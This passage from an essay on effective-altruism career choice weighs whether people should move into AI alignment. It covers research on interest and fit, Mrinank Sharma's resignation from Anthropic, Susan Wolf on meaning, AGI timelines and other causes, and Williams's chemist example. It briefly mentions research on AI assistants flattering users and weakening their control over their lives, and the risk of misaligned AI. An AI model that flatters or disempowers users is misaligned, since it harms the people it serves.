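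Both halves of that experiment took place in one sitting, so it can't show what happens over a career. O'Keefe, Horberg and colleagues (2023) later ran a longer field experiment, in which they gave new liberal arts students a short online exercise presenting interests as something people develop. The exercise increased interest in required maths and science courses among students who did not think of themselves as maths and science people. This is encouraging, but the research team overlapped with the original one, so the study isn't an independent replication.

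There is some reason to expect smaller effects elsewhere. Carol Dweck is best known for similar research on whether people think intelligence is fixed, and the effects found in that research shrank as evidence accumulated. Sisk and colleagues (2018) pooled 43 comparisons, covering about 57,000 students, of programmes teaching that intelligence can grow. The average gain in academic achievement was very small, at 0.08 standard deviations. Beliefs about interest might matter more than beliefs about intelligence, but a change of belief alone is unlikely to make an engineer who finds alignment boring love it.

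Looking for work one already likes does not seem harmful either. In *Finding a Fit or Developing It*, Chen, Ellsworth and Schwarz (2015) compared people who believed that passion comes from finding the right job with those who believed that it grows over time. The first belief led people to look for enjoyment from the start, while the second made them more willing to put other things, such as pay, first. Both groups could end up satisfied and successful, so Whittlestone's route is one of at least two that can work.

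Research on persistence gives some support to the idea that passion makes people more productive. Psychologists often measure "grit", which they define as perseverance and passion for long-term goals. *Much Ado about Grit* (Credé, Tynan and Harms, 2017) pooled 88 samples with 66,807 people and found a correlation of about 0.18 between grit and academic performance, which would account for roughly 3 percent of the variation in academic performance. Jachimowicz and colleagues (2018) thought the link was weak because the standard questionnaire measures perseverance and largely misses passion. They pooled 127 studies with 45,485 participants and found that grit predicted performance better where people were more passionate about the activity. They also surveyed 422 employees about their perseverance and, separately, about whether they had as much passion for their work as they wanted. Employees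 with both got higher ratings from their supervisors.

If that is right, stubbornness alone won't make up for the engineer's lack of interest. But none of these studies experimentally varied how passionate people were, so performing well may lead to passion rather than the other way around. For example, an employee may come to love her job because her supervisor praises her work.

How well a job fits someone's interests also predicts their satisfaction less strongly than the advice to follow one's passion suggests. *Interest Fit and Job Satisfaction* (Hoff et al., 2020) pooled 105 studies and found a correlation of only 0.19 between the two. Pay, colleagues, hours and a decent manager presumably explain some of the remaining variation. So an engineer who finds alignment dull might still be content in an alignment job, and finding it fascinating wouldn't guarantee that she was happy there.

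### Liking a subject and being good at it

At an event for newcomers to effective altruism, the forum contributor Joris noticed that many had studied climate change or gender equality, felt strongly about it, and concluded that their personal fit for it was very good and that it was therefore the best thing they could do. Joris (2024), in *Personal fit is different from the thing that you already like*, thinks many of them were mistaken. They may have overestimated their fit, underestimated how much causes and jobs differ in impact, or believed they wanted to do the most good when they wanted to help one particular cause. He advises people to identify high-impact options before asking which of them they might be very good at.

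The most useful reply came from Amber Dawn, who two years earlier had co-written the post urging longtermists to work on AI. She argued that motivation and existing ties to an issue matter a lot to how well someone suits the work, especially when so many people want the well-known jobs. A young climate campaigner who moves to AI safety out of duty may have the ability, but she will have to compete with people who already have the expertise, many of whom find it easier to work hard because AI interests them.

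The competition for places at MATS supports Amber Dawn's argument, since a lukewarm applicant probably competes with hundreds of people who have been reading about alignment in their spare time. Whittlestone entered the field in 2018, when it had far fewer people to compete with. Many applicants are enthusiastic, but few have experience of running a large engineering project. The argument therefore applies best to entry-level research, where candidates have similar strengths, and less well to an unenthusiastic engineer applying to manage an organisation's operations.

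Ardenlk, who works at 80,000 Hours, kept to its definition of fit as your chance of excelling. Being moved by an issue improves that chance, but it doesn't necessarily make your fit better there than anywhere else. Any cause also includes many different jobs. Someone who cares passionately about the climate may be a poor fit for atmospheric physics but an excellent fit for accounting, whether in a climate charity or an alignment group.

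By this definition, interest matters to fit only to the extent that it affects performance. Amber Dawn could accept the definition and still think interest affects performance a lot, so much of the disagreement is about the size of an effect that nobody has measured for these jobs.

Another commenter, Mjreard, saw the newcomers' reasoning as a common kind of self-deception. People who want to reach a certain conclusion find a vague quantity in the argument, ideally one that only they can judge, and set it as high as they need. Personal fit suits this well, because it is hard to contradict someone who says she would be excellent at flood defences and hopeless at AI. But Lorenzo Buonanno pointed out that people rarely give the same warning to those who study the inner workings of AI models because they already enjoyed it. An AI researcher who has loved mathematics since childhood and decides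 that the world most needs mathematical alignment research has reached a conclusion just as convenient as the climate campaigner's.

Joris's critics also thought ordinary causes offer better openings than he allowed. David T observed that a cause with plenty of money and organisations has more jobs in which an average graduate can be useful. A graduate with quantitative skills might achieve little more at a famous charity evaluator than the next candidate would have, but could transform a small gender-equality charity that has nobody who can analyse data. Here the replaceability argument favours staying with the cause she cares about.

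Todd's career shows how a sound judgement about fit can become out of date. Around 2015 or 2016, 80,000 Hours concluded that it was a good time to work on AI, but Todd kept building effective altruism because it suited his skills better and he was still very uncertain about AI. He doesn't say that he misjudged his skills then, but he now almost wishes he had moved, since people who did so at the time are often senior in the key organisations. As he came to expect advanced AI sooner, he found the case for working on it directly stronger, and he has done so in the last few years.

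### Why Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma worked in AI safety, the field that other people feel guilty about avoiding. He had a doctorate in machine learning from Oxford and had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team since it formed in early 2025. His last day was 9 February 2026. Newspapers around the world reported that he had quit to write poetry.

Sharma begins his resignation letter, *Why I Left Anthropic*, by praising his colleagues' kindness, brilliance and willingness to make difficult decisions. He writes that he has achieved what he wanted to at the company. He had studied why AI models flatter their users, developed and deployed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and written one of the first AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. He says he is especially proud of his recent work on internal transparency and of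 a final project on how AI assistants could "make us less human".

He then writes that "the world is in peril" from AI, biological weapons and many other connected crises. He thinks humanity's wisdom has to grow as fast as its power to affect the world. He says he has repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern what people do, in himself, in wider society and at Anthropic, where "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". In a footnote he names two internal documents in which he discussed those pressures in more detail, and says confidentiality agreements prevent him from sharing them.

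He says he is unsure about his future. He wants to contribute in a way that "feels fully in my integrity" and makes more use of what is particular to him. He feels called to writing that puts poetic truth beside scientific truth, and he thinks both have something to offer in the development of new technology. He hopes "to explore a poetry degree" and looks forward to facilitation, coaching and community building.

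Some of the coverage made Sharma's plans and reasons sound more definite than his letter did. Elliott, in *AI safety boss claims 'world is in peril'*, reported that Sharma was taking a degree in poetry and leaving because of the pressures to set aside what matters most. In the letter, he hopes to take the degree, and he mentions the pressures among several other things before saying that he must go. Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, complained with some justification that the letter was short on specifics. A reader can't tell from it what anyone at Anthropic set aside, or whether Sharma would have stayed if they hadn't.

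Sharma had already published a poetry collection when he resigned, according to *Anthropic AI engineer quits to pursue career in poetry* (Agarwal, 2026). He was also still interested in AI. In January he had co-authored a study that searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it was weakening users' control over their own lives. In the week he resigned, he sent a paper to the writer Iain McGilchrist. In *AI and me and a hero called Mrinank*, McGilchrist quotes Sharma's explanation that he was investigating how AI assistants could limit people's ability to perceive what is valuable.

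Sharma also announced he would move back to the United Kingdom and "become invisible for a period of time", according to Telegraph India's *Anthropic AI safety researcher Mrinank Sharma resigns*. Later that week he reposted the letter on his newsletter and wrote that he was entering a period of silence to rest and reflect. He had not expected so many people to read the letter. He promised readers they would hear from him soon but did not say what work he would do.

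The case is therefore poor evidence for most claims people might use it to support. Sharma did not write that alignment research is useless, that he was bad at it or that he no longer enjoyed it. Elliott quotes Sharma's colleague Ethan Perez, who called his work "critical" to making Anthropic and other AI companies safer. That makes a lack of talent an unlikely explanation, although praise for a departing colleague doesn't show how much he would have contributed in another two years there. His remark about using more of his particularities could be a judgement about fit. His wish to act with integrity sounds more like a moral reason, which would apply however good he was at safeguards research.

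### Susan Wolf on meaning

If the engineer moved into alignment and did the work well but without interest, she might lose some happiness, though she might be happy enough outside work. The philosopher Susan Wolf thinks she could also lose meaning, which is distinct from happiness. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), Wolf argues that a life is meaningful when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". The person has to love something worth loving, or at least feel gripped by it, and engage with it actively by making it, protecting it, studying it or looking after it.

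Each condition excludes some lives. Wolf imagines a woman who lives for her pet goldfish. Her attraction is strong enough, but Wolf doubts that a goldfish can merit that much devotion. Wolf also discusses an old thought experiment in which the gods condemn Sisyphus to push a boulder up a hill forever, then give him a drug that makes him love doing it. He is now happy, but Wolf doesn't think his life has become meaningful. Someone who does valuable work while feeling bored and alienated has the opposite problem. An alignment researcher who saved thousands of lives without caring about any of it could have an extremely useful life but get little meaning from her work.

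Whittlestone's career in AI policy meets all three conditions, if Todd is right that she finds it absorbing. The work also seems worth doing, at least to anyone who takes the risk seriously. Philosophy of mind would have met the conditions too, since she loved it and understanding consciousness is surely a worthwhile aim. Wolf asks only whether a project is worthy of a person's attention, not whether it is the most valuable one available, so her account gives Whittlestone no basis for choosing between the two. By Wolf's standard, a person who has found meaning in philosophy loses nothing by staying, however many lives she might have saved elsewhere.

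The same is true of Sharma. Poetry is clearly worth loving, and he has long been interested in it. His safety work was also worth doing, and he writes about it with pride, so it would be a mistake to infer that he left because it had become meaningless to him. He may have exchanged one meaningful life for another. If so, he must have preferred the second for some other reason, such as the integrity he mentions or a judgement about where he could contribute more.

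Critics of Wolf often ask who decides what is worth loving. She has no theory of objective value and thinks people can do without one, since they already make such judgements and revise them when someone shows them what they have missed. That seems enough to count poetry, flood defences and AI policy as worth loving, since hardly anybody would dispute those cases.

A harder question for people in AI safety is whether a project has to succeed to give a life meaning. Wolf wrote in an earlier essay that a meaningful life is at least somewhat successfully engaged in projects of value. Replying to her in the 2010 book, Robert Adams gave the example of Claus von Stauffenberg, the German officer who tried to kill Hitler in 1944 and was shot when the plot failed. Adams thought the attempt still gave Stauffenberg's life meaning. If Adams is right, alignment research can be meaningful even if it doesn't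 prevent a catastrophe. The engineer then can't dismiss the field as meaningless because it may well fail, although a low chance of success still reduces the expected number of lives saved.

Wolf's account is most useful for describing the sacrifice. If Wolf is right, someone who gives up a profession she loves for one that doesn't interest her may lose much of what makes her life worth living to her. People who urge others into alignment sometimes treat this lack of enthusiasm as a minor discomfort. The move can still be worth the loss, and the loss may not be permanent, since the experiment with black holes suggests that early boredom is partly a response to difficulty.

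### Convinced but unmoved

Many people say they accept the case for AI risk but feel nothing. Those who love alignment work often try to share their excitement by pointing to its scale. They argue that a career in global health might, with great luck, reduce infant deaths in one country by a percent or two, while a well-aligned superintelligence could help end poverty and disease everywhere. They add that someone who works on alignment can stop feeling torn between causes, because such a system might help with all of them, and that the work could protect their own family as well as strangers.

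These are suspiciously neat as reasons for choosing AI over other work. It would be a remarkable coincidence if one job served every other cause and one's own interests too, and the promised benefits depend on success, which is far from assured. An enthusiast can reply that these reasons are only meant to motivate people who have already decided on other grounds. That is reasonable, so long as the engineer really has done so and doesn't let excitement make up for gaps in the argument.

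Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment groups, offers a different answer in his essay *On Caring* (2014). He thinks people can't feel large numbers and should stop waiting to. Most people would give up a few minutes to clean a bird covered in oil after a spill, but nobody feels thousands of times worse on hearing that thousands of birds are in the same state. William Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from oil ponds, and the average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Soares advises multiplying how much one bird matters by the number of birds, then acting on the result even though the feeling hasn't grown to match.

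This should reassure someone who thinks her lack of emotion proves she doesn't really believe in the risk. It may not get her through a working day, because she can know a job is important and still find its tasks unbearable.

She may do better to change her tasks. Qureshi told Todd that many jobs that help with AI involve little daily contact with the parts of the subject that bore people. Todd said that organisations his group had surveyed often named operations, including management, hiring and accounting, as a bottleneck, and that communications and policy were also short of people. His account is more recent than the 2018 impression that operations staff were scarce. Todd also thinks people can move into such roles within a couple of months, even without a background in AI, which sounds optimistic given the low rate of offers in MATS's policy track. But operations is an obvious thing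 to try for an engineer who likes running projects and dislikes reading about neural networks.

Other people keep themselves going with guilt. Soares argues against this in *Replacing Guilt*, a series of posts he began in 2015. He compares guilt to a threat, which is useful if it deters people so that nobody has to carry it out. Someone who feels guilty every evening about what she failed to do that day keeps carrying out the threat without changing her behaviour, so the guilt does her no good. Soares suggests that she treat repeated failure as information instead. If she plans to study machine learning after work but plays computer games every night, she might find that she is exhausted by seven o'clock, and try studying before breakfast.

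He is equally suspicious of the word "should". When a reader notices herself thinking "I should work on alignment", he wants her to set the "should" aside and compare what would happen if she did the work and if she didn't. She may find that she wants to do it because she cares about the people who might die. Or she may find that she felt obliged only because of what her friends would think of her. He also denies that exhausting oneself is a virtue, since what matters is how much a person gets done over years.

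Guilt is sometimes more useful than in the evening ritual he describes. The psychologist June Tangney and her colleagues distinguish guilt about a particular act from shame about oneself. In their research, guilt is associated with apologising and making amends, and shame with hiding and withdrawing. Someone who promised to review a colleague's safety test and forgot may do the review sooner because she feels guilty. But the engineer who feels vaguely bad about her whole career has no particular act to put right, and she can't tell when she has done enough.

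Soares's argument is about which motives work, so it leaves open whether she has a duty to change jobs. How guilty she feels doesn't settle that either. But if guilt is the only thing drawing her towards alignment, she has good reason to doubt that she would last there, and she would learn more from a three-month project than from another year of guilt.

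## Other causes: staying in animal welfare, global health or medicine

*Impending AGI doesn't make everything else unimportant*, a post by a psychotherapist who works with people in AI safety, uses the illustrative case of Alex, who does machine-learning research at a startup that develops anti-ageing drugs. Alex becomes interested in AI and comes to expect AGI soon. He decides that it will either kill everyone or find better drugs than his team could, and that his work is useless either way. He has enough investments to live on, so he quits.

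Alex then applies the same thought to the rest of his life. He stops running, which he did partly for his health, because he can no longer see why his health in twenty years should matter. While flossing, he wonders whether that makes sense either. The therapist imagines him recovering a sense of purpose through two things whose results he can see within weeks: making up with his brother after years of silence, and volunteering to help homeless people find jobs and housing.

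Alex compared his job with what it would have been worth in a world without AGI, when he should have compared it with the other things he could do. Even if there were a 90 percent chance that AGI will make his drugs worthless, the 10 percent chance that it won't would still make his job worth more than sitting at home. He also trains models for a living, which makes him a better candidate for alignment research than most people who worry about whether they should do it.

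Someone might leave another cause to work on AI safety for either of two reasons. They may think that AI will cause their current work, such as developing a drug or running a clinic, to achieve little. Or they may think that their current work will keep all its value but that alignment work is worth more. Alex thinks the first is true of his work. Even if he is wrong about that, he could still do more good in alignment.

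### Three ways for AI to make other work pointless

In the hopeful half of Alex's dilemma, aligned AI solves the problem for us. This is most plausible for research. *How does AI progress affect other EA cause areas* (EA is effective altruism) argues that a sufficiently capable AI could redo earlier research, which would then stop making a difference, and recommends discounting the value of research by the probability that such an AI arrives. But research can still help people in the years before then. If Alex's team finds a drug in 2030 that an AI would have found in 2035, patients get it five years sooner.

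Finding an anti-ageing drug is also only part of the job. Trials are slow because the patients have to age, and a company then has to make the drug and get it to people who may not be able to pay. When the United States cut its foreign aid in 2025, some patients lost access to excellent HIV drugs.

Factory farming may be even harder for AI to end. In August 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Artificial meat is harder than artificial intelligence*, asked Lewis Bollard whether he was just making animals' lives more tolerable until AI solved the problem. Bollard ran the farm animal welfare programme at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. He expected AGI to speed up work on meat substitutes, but said that factory farming was growing by about 2 percent a year and that many people want real meat. Seven American states had already banned cultivated meat, which is grown from animal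 cells. AGI might make cultivated meat cheap only after most governments had banned it.

An aligned AI does what its users want, and most of them want cheap chicken. Meat companies will have AI too, and may use it to run larger, more profitable farms. No industry defends malaria, so AI is more likely to help only the people fighting it. Still, the obstacles Bollard describes may be weaker than they look. If substitutes cost a fraction of the price of chicken, habits could change quickly, and people made rich by AI could afford to pay for better treatment of animals.

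The same argument applies to alignment. Anthropic's automated researchers have already beaten human proposals on several well-defined faults in AI models. Someone who leaves animal research because AI will soon do it better can't assume that AI will take longer to surpass people at alignment research.

The other half of the dilemma, that misaligned AI will kill everyone and so nothing else will have mattered, treats a risk as a certainty. Nuclear war could also wipe out most of what people are working on, yet hardly anyone thinks that nurses and teachers should all switch to preventing it. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 10 from AI, though he has since revised his figures somewhat. A hundredfold difference is a strong reason to put more people on AI. But Ord's estimate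 also leaves a 90 percent chance that AI causes no such catastrophe, in which case the patients doctors cured will still have benefited.

A more cautious version of the argument is that AI will change so much that present plans will be obsolete, so it is sensible to save money, keep options open and wait. *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare* warns against assuming that one strategy will work both before and after transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. For example, a campaign aimed at today's poultry companies might be useless if AI reorganises the industry.

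Waiting also has drawbacks. If everyone in animal welfare paused for ten years, the people who know how to run a campaign would find other jobs, and few would be available afterwards. Some knowledge, such as what causes chickens to suffer, will probably still be useful after the upheaval. Alignment researchers face the same uncertainty, since the systems they are trying to make safe don't exist yet. Defenders of other causes sometimes add that AI's unknown effects may help a plan as often as they hurt it. That seems too optimistic for a detailed plan, such as a twenty-year plan to build district clinics, because upheaval is more likely to wreck it than improve it.

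All three arguments become weaker if the change is gradual. In 1951 Bertrand Russell predicted that, barring something unforeseeable, the century would end with human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government. None of these happened, and ordinary diplomacy and conventional weapons continued to matter. One failed forecast is weak evidence about AI, especially since the world came close to nuclear war more than once. But it is a reason to assign less than 100 percent probability to any list of two or three outcomes, including Alex's.

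AI can also make other work more valuable. A person who wants to build a biological weapon mostly lacks the knowledge. If AI supplies it, controls on buying the ingredients become much more important. By contrast, *Should recent AI progress change the plans of people working on global health* suggests being less excited about deworming and similar programmes if AI is likely to bring very fast economic growth. Deworming is supposed to raise children's incomes over many years, and fast growth might make them richer anyway. So a general rule that AI makes other causes useless, or even that it halves their value, will be wrong about many projects.

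These replies only address undercutting. Someone who thinks AI is a bigger problem can accept them all and still urge Alex to move.

### A break-even calculation

The two claims can go into one calculation. All the numbers below are invented, and a unit of good is whatever Alex cares about.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| A year of AI safety work by an average worker | 100 units |
| A year of anti-ageing research by an average worker, if AI doesn't make it pointless | 60 units |
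| Alex's output in AI safety, relative to the average worker | 0.5 |
| Alex's output in anti-ageing research, relative to the average worker | 1.5 |
| Probability that AI makes the anti-ageing research pointless | *p* |

In AI safety Alex produces 100 × 0.5 = 50 units a year. In anti-ageing research he produces 60 × 1.5 × (1 − *p*), or 90 × (1 − *p*). The two are equal when

1 − *p* = 50 / 90, so *p* ≈ 0.44.

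If he thinks there is less than a 44 percent chance that AI will make his drugs pointless, he should stay in his job. At 60 percent, the job is worth only 36 units and he should leave. Even at 90 percent it is worth 9 units, so by this calculation doing it is still better than staying at home.

Undercutting depends on *p*, and outweighing depends on the other four numbers. If Alex were as good at alignment as the average worker, he would produce 100 units a year there, against at most 90 in drug research, so he should move even if AI had no chance of spoiling his drugs. If AI safety work were worth 1,000 units a year instead of 100, he would do better there even at a tenth of the average output. In the flood-defence example, AI safety came out forty times ahead on an unmeasured guess about the risk, so discounting the alternative by 44 percent would hardly have mattered.

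AI might also destroy only part of the work's value. Suppose Alex puts the chance of transformative AI at 60 percent, but thinks his research would keep 30 percent of its value even then. His expected loss is 0.6 × 0.7 = 42 percent, and his year in drug research is worth 52 units. He should stay, by a narrow margin. If he had assumed that AI would make the research worthless, he would have left.

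### How soon the benefits arrive

The probability *p* depends heavily on how long the work takes to help anyone. Suppose that each year there is a 10 percent chance that AI arrives and makes work like Alex's pointless. The chance that the work still matters after *t* years is then 0.9ᵗ.

| Years until the work helps anyone | Chance that it still matters | Value of Alex's 90 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 81 |
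| 3 | 73% | 66 |
| 5 | 59% | 53 |
| 10 | 35% | 31 |
| 15 | 21% | 19 |

Drug research beats Alex's 50 units in AI safety only if it becomes useful within about five and a half years, which is quick for a new drug. But alignment research can also come too late. If his would take five years to become useful, and the figure of 100 units left out that delay, his 50 units shrink to about 30. Drug research is then the better choice if it becomes useful within about ten and a half years.

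Insecticide-treated bed nets, which are popular with effective altruists, last for about three years, so a donor who buys them this year has little reason to care what AI does in 2036. Farming reforms can take much longer. Bollard describes a technology that lets hatcheries determine a chick's sex before it hatches, so that they don't kill the males on their first day. It went from a vague idea to use in a third of the European egg industry in about ten years, with perhaps $10 million of early public and charitable money. Bollard estimates that it has spared about 200 million chicks, but in the table a ten-year project keeps only 35 percent of its value.

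AI risk reduces the expected benefit of saving lives. A bed net that saves a two-year-old may give her another sixty years, but she gets only a few of them if AI kills everyone soon afterwards. If there is a 20 percent chance that this happens in five years, her expected gain is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 5 = 49 years. She loses about a fifth of the benefit, so the net is still worth providing. The benefits of relieving pain can come much sooner. A meat chicken lives for about six weeks, so she gets the full benefit of a better barn long before anyone knows how AI turned out.

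In *Do short AI timelines demand short giving timelines*, a biologist who works on chronic lung disease faces a dilemma much like Alex's. They reason that if superintelligence goes badly, they won't be around to help anyone in 2040, and if it goes well, nobody will much need their help. The biologist sees this as a reason to give as much as possible to global health now. They take AI seriously but say they have neither the technical skills nor the policy conviction to work on its safety.

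One reply doubted that the outcomes were so binary. AI might leave billions without work while returns on savings soared, and someone who had saved would then have more to give to people who badly needed it. Animals might also need help even if AI had gone well for humans. Giving now makes more sense in the two extreme scenarios, but saving makes more sense for an outcome in between, so the biologist needs to judge how likely each is.

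### One best cause, or a spread

Suppose everyone in effective altruism did the break-even calculation and AI safety came out ahead. Because of diminishing returns, it wouldn't follow that they should all work on it. Take a movement of 100 people with two causes. If *n* people work on AI safety they do 100 × √*n* units of good, and if *n* people work on animal welfare they do 50 × √*n*. (With a square root, four times as many people achieve only twice as much.)

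If all 100 people work on AI safety, they do 1,000 units of good. If 80 work on AI safety and 20 on animal welfare, they do 894 + 224 = 1,118 units, which is the most they can do. The movement should therefore have a fifth of its people work on animal welfare, even though a group of any given size would do twice as much good in AI safety.

One person joining AI safety or animal welfare barely changes the size of either field, so she doesn't need to divide her career between them and can go where one more person adds most. If 50 people already work on each cause, she adds 7.0 units in AI safety and 3.5 in animal welfare. If 95 work on AI safety and 5 on animal welfare, she adds 5.1 units in AI safety and 10.7 in animal welfare. If people chose this way one after another, they would end up close to the best split without anyone planning it.

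That works only if they know where the others are working. If a persuasive post sends thirty people into AI safety in the same month, each of them might have been right to go if the other twenty-nine had stayed. Some people inside the movement think AI takes so many of the most capable people that other fields are stagnating, including some that matter for AI. Others think too few go into AI, because the work is intimidating or they dislike the culture around it.

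Uncertainty is a weaker reason for one person to stay in her current job than it sounds. Suppose she thinks her AI safety work has a 60 percent chance of being worth 100 units and a 40 percent chance of being worth nothing, while her current job is certain to be worth 50. The expected value of the AI safety work is 60, so by that measure she should move, however unsure she feels. A movement has an extra reason to spread its people across causes, because those who stay in animal welfare preserve the field's skills and learn what works, and others can join them later if the bet on AI safety fails.

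In a reply under *AI can solve all EA problems, so why keep focusing on them*, a commenter called simon suggested that people stay in other areas because they doubt they could have much impact on AI, but can use their time or money productively on causes such as global health. If he means that their expected impact on AI is small, he is making a claim about where they can do the most good, and it may well be true of many people. Some people would prefer a smaller, surer result even if its expected value were lower, because they want to know that they made a difference. That is understandable, but their certainty doesn't benefit the people they could otherwise have helped.

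### People who expect AGI and stay where they are

In *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, Conrad (2026), who funds alternatives to meat, says he thinks there is at least a 50 percent chance of AGI or transformative AI within one to six years. (The invented 10 percent a year in the table above amounts to 41 percent over five years, within his five-year range of 25 to 60 percent.) He thinks funders outside AI are making the same mistake as global health and climate funders who failed to prepare for a Trump victory in the 2024 American election, though it was about as likely as not.

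He advises them to ask what will hold their cause back if science speeds up. AI might solve the technical problems of cultivated meat but not the legal ones, so a funder who expects AGI should probably spend more on policy. Bollard's worry about bans also supports spending more on policy. Conrad also wants funders to learn enough about AI to recognise an emergency, in case everyone has to drop their other work for a year.

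A reader called Dicentra found it odd that Conrad had changed his mind so much about AI without reconsidering his own job. Conrad agreed. He had been thinking about it for months, and had written the post for people who weren't planning to switch. But he doubted that many funders in global health or animal welfare would move to AI safety. He argued that they have a comparative advantage in their own field, and that an AI safety organisation would probably do better to hire someone with years of experience in AI. He also mentioned personal identity and ties to their organisations, and admitted that all of this might, on some level, be denial.

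Conrad was partly predicting what funders will do, so it would be unfair to treat every item as a justification. Only comparative advantage bears on where funders would do the most good. A later reply in *Non-AI grantmakers should be pricing in AGI timelines more* objected that someone who would make a poor AI grantmaker might still be useful to AI safety in another job. That is right, since a person has to compare her job with every realistic alternative, but the reply doesn't identify a job that Conrad would do better. The same reader also worried that funders like Conrad could attract donations that would otherwise go to AI safety, which is a serious concern if the money comes from the same few donors.

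Some people choose other work because of what they expect from AI. *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* gives an 80 percent chance of AGI before the end of 2029, and its author says that awareness of the dangers was crucial in forming the priorities that led to healthtech. *AI does not absolve us of helping animals* rejects that kind of forecast. Its author expects cautious regulators to restrict AI sharply in his lifetime, so he gives the AI question no professional attention and sees no conflict to resolve.

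*Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* (2025) argues that people outside AI safety often act as though transformative AI weren't coming, and that every cause should check whether its projects would survive it. Conrad passes that test because he plans for AGI, explains why he expects people like him to stay, and says which part of his reasoning he distrusts.

### Guzey's objection to careers in existential risk

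Alexey Guzey thinks it is a mistake to go into this work at all. In *Why you shouldn't build your career around existential risk*, he begins with a claim he calls almost metaphysical, that people bring about more of whatever they pay attention to. His argument about incentives is easier to assess. He borrows a remark from the writer Patrick MacKenzie that people who want a problem solved should make it someone's project, and people who don't want it solved should make it someone's job. Someone who has spent twenty years warning about AI would lose her career and much of her standing if the danger turned out to be small, so she has a motive to keep believing in it.

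AI safety professionals' jobs depend on AI risk, which is a good reason to be careful with what they say about its size but a poor reason to leave the work undone. Oncologists depend on cancer and civil engineers depend on floods, yet few people think either profession makes its problem worse by existing. Animal campaigners would also lose their jobs if factory farming ended. Alignment researchers may have less of a conflict of interest than most, because many could earn more by building AI than by making it safe.

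Guzey accepts that his argument doesn't apply to every danger. He thinks it would be amazing to work on an asteroid that was going to hit the Earth in ten years, because it would be a concrete problem that people would deal with before moving on. People who expect AGI within ten years think they are in roughly that position. Guzey disagrees with them mainly about whether the threat is real, since he describes people in the field as having fallen for frightening thought experiments when they were young.

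He also counts what they might have done instead, such as curing diseases or making art. And he thinks the warnings backfired. Sam Altman has said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of stopping AI research, probably did more than anyone to speed up AGI, partly by inspiring Altman to start OpenAI. If so, work on AI risk has already done some harm. For someone choosing a job, though, this is stronger evidence against founding companies and raising excitement than against testing a model for hidden aims.

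### Other problems that AI may bring

The LessWrong post *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* (2025) makes a gentler complaint from within the field. The writer had met an AI safety researcher who was fairly sure that alignment would be solved by default. When the researcher told people this, they asked whether he was more than 99 percent sure, and whether he shouldn't keep working for the sake of the other 1 percent. The writer grants that 1 percent of something enormous is still a lot, but argues that a problem that has become a hundred times less important may no longer be the most important one. The writer thinks people should be able to say so and step back without losing their friends' approval.

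The flood-defence example supports this, since a hundredfold cut was enough to reverse the advice. The researcher may have been too confident, though. One person replied that alignment by default is a minority opinion, even among well-informed people, and the contributor agreed that a probability above 99 percent seemed too high. If the problem has a 50 percent chance of solving itself, the expected benefit of working on it only halves.

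Despite the title, most of the other things the contributor wants people to care about are consequences of AI. They include how society can use it responsibly, how to keep it secure and how to avoid making conscious AI systems suffer on a huge scale. Another commenter thought that alignment still had to come first, because once AI can do every job, people will have nothing to bargain with and will survive only if the most powerful AI systems care about them for their own sake. The contributor replied that alignment is necessary but not sufficient, since AI that obeys its owners perfectly could still serve a dictator.

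In 2025 William MacAskill, the philosopher who imagined Sophie the charity doctor, made a related proposal that effective altruists widen their work on the transition to advanced AI beyond alignment. He wanted them to include questions such as what people owe to AI systems that may be conscious and how to prevent a small group from using AI to seize power. This work would suit lawyers, political scientists and moral philosophers who have no talent for training models. An animal campaigner could join them without abandoning her cause, by working on how AI companies train their systems to treat animals. *Longtermists Should Work on AI* included almost as wide a range of jobs, but used it to argue that hardly anyone had an excuse for not working on AI.

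Whether somebody works "on AI" matters less as the definition widens. An animal welfare campaigner still has to choose between persuading an AI company to consider chickens and persuading a supermarket to stop buying eggs from caged hens. If the supermarket agrees to change its supplier this year, the hens will be better off by next year. The AI company's decision could affect far more animals, but she is much less sure that it would, and the company may replace the model in six months.

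## The right to refuse: George the chemist and the limits of moral demands

Suppose the civil engineer does well on a trial project in alignment, the hiring manager expects her to be far better than the next candidate, and her firm can find a good successor. She accepts that she would do more good in alignment than anywhere else, but she still wants to design flood defences. If she is morally permitted to refuse the alignment job, people must sometimes be free to do less good than they could.

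Almost everybody believes this about small choices. Few people think it wrong to spend a Saturday gardening when a food bank needs volunteers, though some philosophers doubt that we are free to do so. Even if we are, that freedom may not extend to a choice worth 8,000 expected lives.

### George's job offer

*Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams, 1973) is a debate in which J. J. C. Smart defends utilitarianism and Bernard Williams attacks it. One of Williams's examples is a chemist called George, who has just finished his doctorate and can't find a job. Poor health limits the work he can do. His wife works to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept, because he opposes such weapons. The older man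 isn't keen on them either, but the research will continue without George. If he refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no scruples and will probably push the research along faster. The older chemist wants George partly because this man's zeal alarms him.

A utilitarian can easily conclude that George should take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams expects many readers to wonder whether that could be the right answer.

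Williams argues that a utilitarian can't side with those readers by counting how bad George would feel. If taking the job is best, then George's guilt rests on a mistake by utilitarian standards, and a utilitarian has reasons to ignore such feelings. Williams imagines a society where most people are so prejudiced that the mere presence of a harmless minority distresses them. A utilitarian who counted all this distress might have to support removing the minority. He can avoid that conclusion by refusing to count distress that comes from mistaken views, but then he can't count George's either.

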